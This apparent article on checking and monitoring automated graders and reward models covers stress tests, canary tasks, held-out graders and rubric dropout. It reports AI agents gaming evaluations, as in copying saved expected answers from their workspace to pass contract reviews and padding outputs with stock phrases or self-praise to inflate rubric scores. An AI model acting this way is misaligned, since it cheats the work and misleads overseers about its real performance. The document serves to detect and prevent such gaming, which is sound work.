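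An expert needs tens of hours to grade one PaperBench attempt, while o3-mini can grade one for about $66. The larger o1 model costs $830 and scored only 0.84, so Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as the judge. Some of the labelled reproductions started from the original researchers' code, which agents taking the benchmark aren't allowed to use, so the judge's accuracy on agents' work could differ. Starace and colleagues say the judge is less accurate than an expert and call for tests with submissions designed to fool it.

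GDPval's experts ranked finished work by overall quality, so its check comes closest to testing the target. In the other three checks, people and the proxy mostly applied the same written criteria. The gap between the grader's 66% agreement and the experts' 71% looks larger after allowing for chance. If random choices would agree half the time, the grader is 16 points above chance and the experts are 21 points above. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

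In the RAND study, Dev and colleagues tested five ways of instructing a grader and found that simply giving it the experts' rubric usually worked best. After they adjusted for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than the nonexperts' on school essays, a statistically significant difference, and 1.5 points lower on biology answers, which was not significant. Only three nonexperts graded each set. Dev and colleagues recommend using automated graders to replace or assist nonexperts in large evaluations, and encourage developers to check the graders against experts first.

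The labels in such a check should come from people, and one of the RAND methods shows why. An optimiser rewrote the grader's instructions to reduce its error on examples that one language model had written and another had scored. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the new instructions raised the error against human scores from 9.8% to 46.9% on HarmBench, a set of responses to harmful requests. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimiser overfitted to the artificial examples.

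### When a check still applies

A labelled sample is evidence of how well the proxy grades outputs like those in the sample. In the RAND study, for example, all 48 biology answers came from Mistral-7B, a small model. The result is good evidence about how GPT-4.1 grades such answers, but a stronger model may make mistakes that are harder for a grader to catch. The sample is also weaker evidence about new kinds of question, and about outputs that a developer has selected for a high proxy score or trained a model to produce for that purpose.

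A fresh sample can show whether the old error rates still hold, even if it is too small to measure the gain precisely. In the worked example, specificity fell from 0.80 to 0.60. With 100 bad outputs from each model, the 95% margin for that 20-point fall would be about ±12 points, small enough to show that the grader passes a larger share of the new model's bad outputs. About 45% of the new model's outputs are bad, so experts would need to label about 220 at random to find 100 bad ones.

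## Testing and monitoring a proxy under optimisation

Selection and training change a system's outputs, so developers also need to test the proxy on the kinds of output that optimisation might produce, and to keep checking it during training. Many of these tests need few expert labels because the developer already knows the right verdict.

### Stress tests before use

The easiest test to run is to submit work that deserves no credit. For a text grader, this could be an empty answer, a copy of the question or a paragraph about something else. For an agent benchmark, it could be an agent that does nothing. FieldWorkArena, which gave full marks to an empty response, would have failed this test. A score above zero isn't always a fault. In the surgical wound example, one rubric formula gave an empty answer 0.29 for not recommending antibiotics. But the developer should know that baseline, because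 a system that scores 0.40 on the same scale has achieved very little.

Developers can test whether a grader detects important errors by planting them in answers that experts have approved. They change one thing in each answer, for example replacing "call the clinic today" with "call the clinic if the fever lasts a week". For comparison, they also make a harmless edit to each original answer, such as a paraphrase. If a grader fails 80 of 100 answers with a planted error and 15 of 100 paraphrases, some of the 80 failures are probably caused by the editing rather than the error. The 20 missed errors are the more useful result, because they show which errors a policy could make without being penalised.

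The opposite test gives the grader bad work that looks polished. In one of Wahi's cases, a code library contained login credentials for a live system and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and described the error handling as defensive. It had read the faulty code but misjudged it, so telling it to read more carefully would probably not have helped. Developers can make more such cases by having a model rewrite known bad outputs in a confident, orderly style, then checking that the fault remains.

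If a grader catches all of 100 planted errors of one type, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3% of that type. The test doesn't measure how often the grader misses errors that nobody thought to plant.

### Tasks that cannot be solved honestly

Wahi found by accident that an impossible task can expose gaming. In a set of 47 contract reviews, one had a faulty reference answer that required the agent to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation. No honest reading of the contract would produce that answer, yet some runs passed all 47 cases. The agents had found saved results from earlier evaluations in their workspace and copied the expected answers.

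Without access to those files, the same system passed 68.1% of the cases. Across six sets of tasks, the runs that exploited saved answers all scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The agents also lost their tools in the clean runs, which could explain part of the drop.

Wahi now plants impossible cases and calls them canaries. A perfect score triggers an investigation before anyone accepts the result. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) applies the idea to programming with tests that contradict the written task, so only code that departs from the instructions can pass.

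A single impossible task, or canary, is a weak test of an agent that cheats only occasionally. If an agent would cheat on 10% of canaries, independently each time, one canary has a 10% chance of catching it and ten have about a 65% chance. Models may cheat more when they are stuck, so the rate measured on canaries may be higher than the rate on ordinary work. Developers should keep canaries out of training that rewards passing, because only cheating would earn the reward.

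### Labelling the winners of best-of-n

Stress tests depend on someone imagining the flaw first, but best-of-n sampling can find flaws that nobody has imagined, because it searches the policy's outputs for those the proxy scores highest.

Suppose a developer draws 256 answers to each of 100 prompts and scores them all with the proxy. For each prompt, the developer picks the highest-scoring answer among the first 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, and experts label these winners without knowing which set size each came from. Each set is the first quarter of the next, so a quarter of the time the same answer wins again and needs no new label. That leaves about 400 labels, which would cost about $3,700 at the Rwandan study's $9.17 each. Scoring all 25,600 answers at 12 cents each would cost another $3,100.

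The results might look like these invented figures.

| Answers drawn (n) | Average proxy score, out of 100 | Winners that experts pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60% |
| 4 | 72 | 67% |
| 16 | 80 | 70% |
| 64 | 86 | 69% |
| 256 | 91 | 61% |

Selection improves the answers up to n = 16, though the proxy score does not reliably measure by how much. Between n = 16 and n = 64, the proxy score rises by six points, but the experts see no benefit. At n = 256, the experts pass a smaller share of the answers, which suggests overoptimisation.

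With only 100 prompts, the developer has to compare winners prompt by prompt to be reasonably sure of that fall. Suppose that between n = 16 and n = 256, the winner went from good to bad on 15 prompts and from bad to good on six. The share of good winners falls by 9 points, with a 95% margin of error of ±8.8. Treating the two sets of winners as unrelated samples would give a margin of ±13, too wide to show a fall.

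The developer should then read the bad winners at n = 256 to find what they have in common. If a flaw occurs in one answer in 1,000 and answers with it always get the top score, it would appear in the winning answer for about 23 of the 100 prompts, whereas a random sample of 100 answers would probably miss it.

A clean curve shows that the proxy can withstand selection from the current policy, up to the largest n tested. The developer should repeat the test on later checkpoints, because training changes the policy.

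### A held-out grader during training

The main safeguard during training is a second grader whose scores never enter the reward. At each checkpoint, both graders score the policy's answers to the same prompts, which should not come from the training set.

*Rubric Dropout* made this comparison while training Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to the hard part of HealthBench. Both scores rose until about step 240, when Sonnet's peaked at 31.2%. Sonnet's score then fell while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, Sonnet's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

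The two graders don't need to give equally high scores. If Sonnet always scored answers 20 points lower, its curve would shift down but keep the same shape, so a constant bias can't explain why one score falls as the other rises. A bias that changes with the outputs could explain it, for instance if the held-out grader penalises long answers and the policy's answers keep getting longer. Reading some of the answers helps rule that out.

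A held-out grader that is expensive per answer can still be affordable if it grades only a small sample. Sonnet cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy produced about 50,000 training answers between checkpoints, but the reference panel graded only 300 at each checkpoint. One held-out grader at 20 times the price would have added about 12% to the cost of grading.

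To detect criteria missing from the rubric, the developer also needs a grader that judges the answers without it.

A developer can't assume that the stopping point from an earlier run will suit a new one. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) found that overoptimisation could begin at different steps in runs with identical data but different random seeds. They also found overoptimisation hard to reverse, so developers should save checkpoints to return to.

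### The self-internalisation gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning signal that doesn't require a second grader. It compares the policy's answers with and without access to the rubric. If training teaches the policy to meet the rubrics' criteria, its answers without the rubric should become more like its answers with it.

At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and drew ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then used the same policy to calculate how probable each answer was, once with the rubric in view and once without it. The self-internalisation gap is

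gap = average of [ℓ(answer given the prompt) − ℓ(answer given the prompt and rubric)],

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. For example, if the answers average −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. If later training raises the first figure to −1.0, the gap closes to −0.1. On average the gap cannot be above zero, and its size estimates the KL divergence per token between the two ways of answering.

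In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the reference panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The correlation alone is modest evidence, because any two measures that rise early in training and then level off will be correlated. The timing of the peaks is more convincing, since in all four runs the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score peaking. With the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero partway through training and then stalled or widened, while the training score kept rising.

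For medical policies of three sizes trained with the weak judge, stopping when the gap peaked would have kept the panel score within 0.13 percentage points of the best checkpoint's, a much smaller loss than from stopping when the training score peaked.

The gap could also close if the policy's answers with the rubric fell to the level of its ordinary ones. The researchers checked this in the runs with the weak judge. The medical policy's answers with the rubric scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, about twice the highest score of its ordinary answers. Longer answers did not explain the pattern either, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stalled.

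However, the gap measures only how far the policy has absorbed the rubric. With the strong judge, it kept closing until the end of training, so a developer tracking it would not have learned that the rubric was missing criteria. Measuring the gap also requires access to the policy's token probabilities, and the evidence comes from one run per configuration.

### Finding the start of hacking in training logs

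A training run leaves a log of prompts, outputs and scores, and the outputs often show what the policy has learned to exploit. Wang and colleagues built an agent to read these logs and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which they had dated the start of hacking. The agent could see the rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or which feature earned the bonus. They compared it with a simpler monitor that checked three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and could not choose where to look.

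| Run | Reference start (range) | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |
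| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

The agent's six estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Four fell within the reference range, and the other two were five and six steps early. The agent cost about 5 cents per run, compared with 0.3 cents for the simple monitor. The same language model working through a general coding tool also found hacking in all six runs, but its estimates were off by an average of 33 steps.

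In its successful searches, the agent sampled outputs from across the run, looked for a habit that had become more common, and then narrowed down when it spread. In one HealthBench run, it noticed that answers increasingly ended with an invitation beginning "feel free". In a development test with a different model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints and so dated the start of a habit too late. It chose step 631, when the habit was already obvious, but the reference was step 116.

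A person can search in the same way by reading about 20 high-scoring outputs from each of several checkpoints. If a habit appears in 20% of high-scoring outputs, a sample of 20 will almost certainly include it. Recognising it is harder without knowing what to look for. When five of the researchers labelled whether 120 outputs showed a particular habit, pairs of them gave the same label 85% of the time, but they were working from a description of the habit.

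These tests don't show how well the agent would work as an alarm. It read finished logs, so it could use later outputs to interpret earlier ones. All six runs contained hacking, so the tests couldn't measure its false alarm rate. The planted features were also visible habits of wording or layout, and a policy that learned to make plausible false claims might leave no such pattern.

### Limits on KL divergence and combined graders

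Detection tells a developer when to stop. Other remedies try to make the reward harder to exploit, so that training can continue for longer.

A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy moves further from its starting point. It needs no extra grading, but the right strength depends on the proxy's errors. All the main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues included a small penalty, and the medical policy trained with the weak judge still overoptimised. A larger penalty would also restrain real improvement. Even a strict limit on this movement may not stop a policy from exploiting rare, enormous errors in the proxy.

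An ensemble combines the scores of several graders. Suppose three reward models each score a sound answer 0.7. A second answer exploits a flaw in the first model and scores 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6. Averaging favours the second answer, 0.73 to 0.70. Pessimistic scoring uses the lowest score, or subtracts a penalty when the scores differ. Here the lowest score favours the sound answer, 0.7 to 0.6. If all three models share the flaw and score the second answer 1.0, neither averaging nor pessimistic scoring helps. Pessimistic scoring can also penalise a good but unusual answer if its scores differ between graders.

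Three graders also cost about three times as much as one, and they may not prevent overoptimisation. When Ye and Benton trained a model to write short stories, they combined three grading prompts and averaged six gradings of each output, but the model still overoptimised the combined score. All three prompts ran on the same small model, so their gradings probably shared many errors.

### Rubric dropout

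Rubric dropout removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step. All answers to a prompt in that step are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion adds nothing to the reward when that criterion is dropped. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's average percentage scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600. The last column gives the highest score the run without dropout reached at any point.

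| Policy and subject | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout | Peak without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout reduced the decline from training too long but did not prevent it. With the largest science policy, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout and 21.5 points without it. In every row, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout. The peaks are somewhat inflated because each is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements, but in science the differences are too large for that to matter. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't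 locate the peak accurately.

The researchers recommend dropout rates of 30% to 50%. In medicine, the largest policy did slightly worse with a 60% rate than with no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

The smaller gains may be due to chance. The 4-billion-parameter medical policy scored 26.2 and 23.1 in two training runs with 50% dropout, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The science gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest policy are more convincing, though each comes from a single run.

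Dropout also works less well when several criteria reward the same behaviour, because one of them usually remains and keeps rewarding it. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raised the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Each method was run twice, and the 2.8-point gain compares only the second runs. Averaging both runs for each method reduces that gain to about 0.9 points.

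### Fresh feedback from experts

A more expensive remedy is to pause training periodically, have experts judge the policy's latest outputs, and update the proxy with their judgements before continuing, so that its training data includes the kinds of output the policy has begun to produce.

Ye and Benton tested this by having Qwen3-8B write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 write plans for AI safety experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for the expert and gave each output a score and a detailed critique. The proxy was another copy of the model being trained. They measured success as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings.

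Training on the original proxy achieved 8% of that improvement for stories and 39% for plans. Using the expert's feedback to rewrite the proxy's grading instructions raised the figure for stories to up to 35%, with about one-fiftieth of the expert gradings, but didn't help for plans. Fine-tuning the proxy on the critiques achieved about 80% of the improvement for stories with as little as one-twentieth of the gradings, and all of it with a third. For plans, it achieved all of the improvement with a tenth of the gradings.

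When the researchers trained the story proxy on the expert's scores without written critiques, the policy overoptimised it within 200 steps after every update. Critiques alone worked as well as critiques with scores, which would help if people find it easier to explain a fault than to give a consistent number.

Even the cheaper versions would be expensive with human experts, because the lightest schedule for fine-tuning the story proxy began with 3,000 gradings and added 1,500 in each round. A written critique would probably cost more than a rating. People's judgments may also vary more than a single model's, which would make them harder for the proxy to learn.

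Checking the proxy takes fewer gradings than updating it. When the researchers revised the grading instructions, they checked for overoptimisation with 100 expert gradings every 50 steps. Reliably measuring the correlation between proxy and expert scores took around 1,000 expert gradings. The expert's score sometimes fell even when the correlation was positive.

### When the held-out grader becomes a target

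A held-out grader remains independent only while nobody optimises for its score. Choosing a checkpoint by that score applies mild selection pressure. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest-scoring one will appear, on average, about 3.7 points better than it is. The effect is smaller when all checkpoints answer the same prompts, because they share some of the error. A team that also uses the grader to choose the learning rate, the rubric and the training data applies much more pressure.

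Wahi saw a similar effect while tuning a judge. The judge's scores exactly matched the reference scores for 80% of the 15 code repositories used for tuning, but for only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

Held-out cases help if there are enough of them. In another of Wahi's projects, a round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged system could change the result by one case, so this is weaker evidence of a general gain than Wahi considers it.

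Optimising a stronger grader without limit is also unsafe. When Ye and Benton trained directly on the expert model's scores, the outputs eventually became repetitive, and the researchers had to choose by hand where to stop training. The expert model's scores also defined success, so the results don't show whether people would have preferred the stories. A team that adds its held-out grader to the reward therefore needs a new held-out grader. It should also reserve some prompts and expert labels for a single final check.

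### A worked decision

Suppose a team has trained an assistant to answer patients' questions. On 2,000 test prompts, the assistant's pass rate under the proxy rose from 62% to 80%. Under a stronger held-out grader, which the team used to choose the checkpoint, it rose from 60% to 68%. The team can afford 300 expert labels.

The labels are more useful for comparing the chosen checkpoint with the old model, on 150 fresh prompts that both models answer, than for locating a peak during training. Fifty labels at each of six checkpoints would give margins of about ±13 points, which is too wide to locate a peak. The held-out grader can locate it more cheaply.

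The experts pass 90 of the old model's answers and 99 of the new model's. The new model does better on 24 prompts and worse on 15, so the gain is 6 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to +14. The team could use prediction-powered inference to combine the experts' labels with the held-out grader's verdicts on another 1,850 fresh prompts. If the grader's verdicts showed the same gain on the labelled and unlabelled prompts, and their changes between the two models had a correlation of 0.6 with the experts', the margin would narrow from ±8 to about ±6.6 points, and the interval would still include zero.

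The team can report all three gains and say that the proxy overstated the improvement, because the proxy's 18-point gain is outside the experts' interval. It cannot yet claim that the new model is better. It also should not report the held-out grader's 8 points as the true gain, because it used that grader to choose the checkpoint.

Next, the team should read the 15 answers that got worse and a sample of those that the proxy passed but the held-out grader failed. Suppose many of these answers list symptoms without telling the patient when to call the clinic. The team can remove that advice from 100 good answers and count how many the proxy still passes. If it passes most of them, the team should repair the proxy and restart from a checkpoint saved before the omission spread, since more training on the same reward would probably make the omission more common.

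In the new run, the team could stop training once the held-out score has gone three checkpoints without a new high, then return to the checkpoint with the highest score. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score peaked at step 250, so this rule would have ended training by step 325 and shortened the run by about a third. The team should also stop early if a new pattern becomes common in the high-scoring answers and experts judge it harmful.

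If the answers reveal no common fault, the team may need more labels. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true gain of 6 points, it would need a total of about 560 prompts, which means 820 more labels at a cost of about $7,500. It should set the number of labels in advance, because checking after every batch and stopping at the first favourable result would make it more likely to mistake a lucky error for a gain. If the final interval still includes zero, the team should keep the old model or decide whether such a small possible gain is worth further expense.
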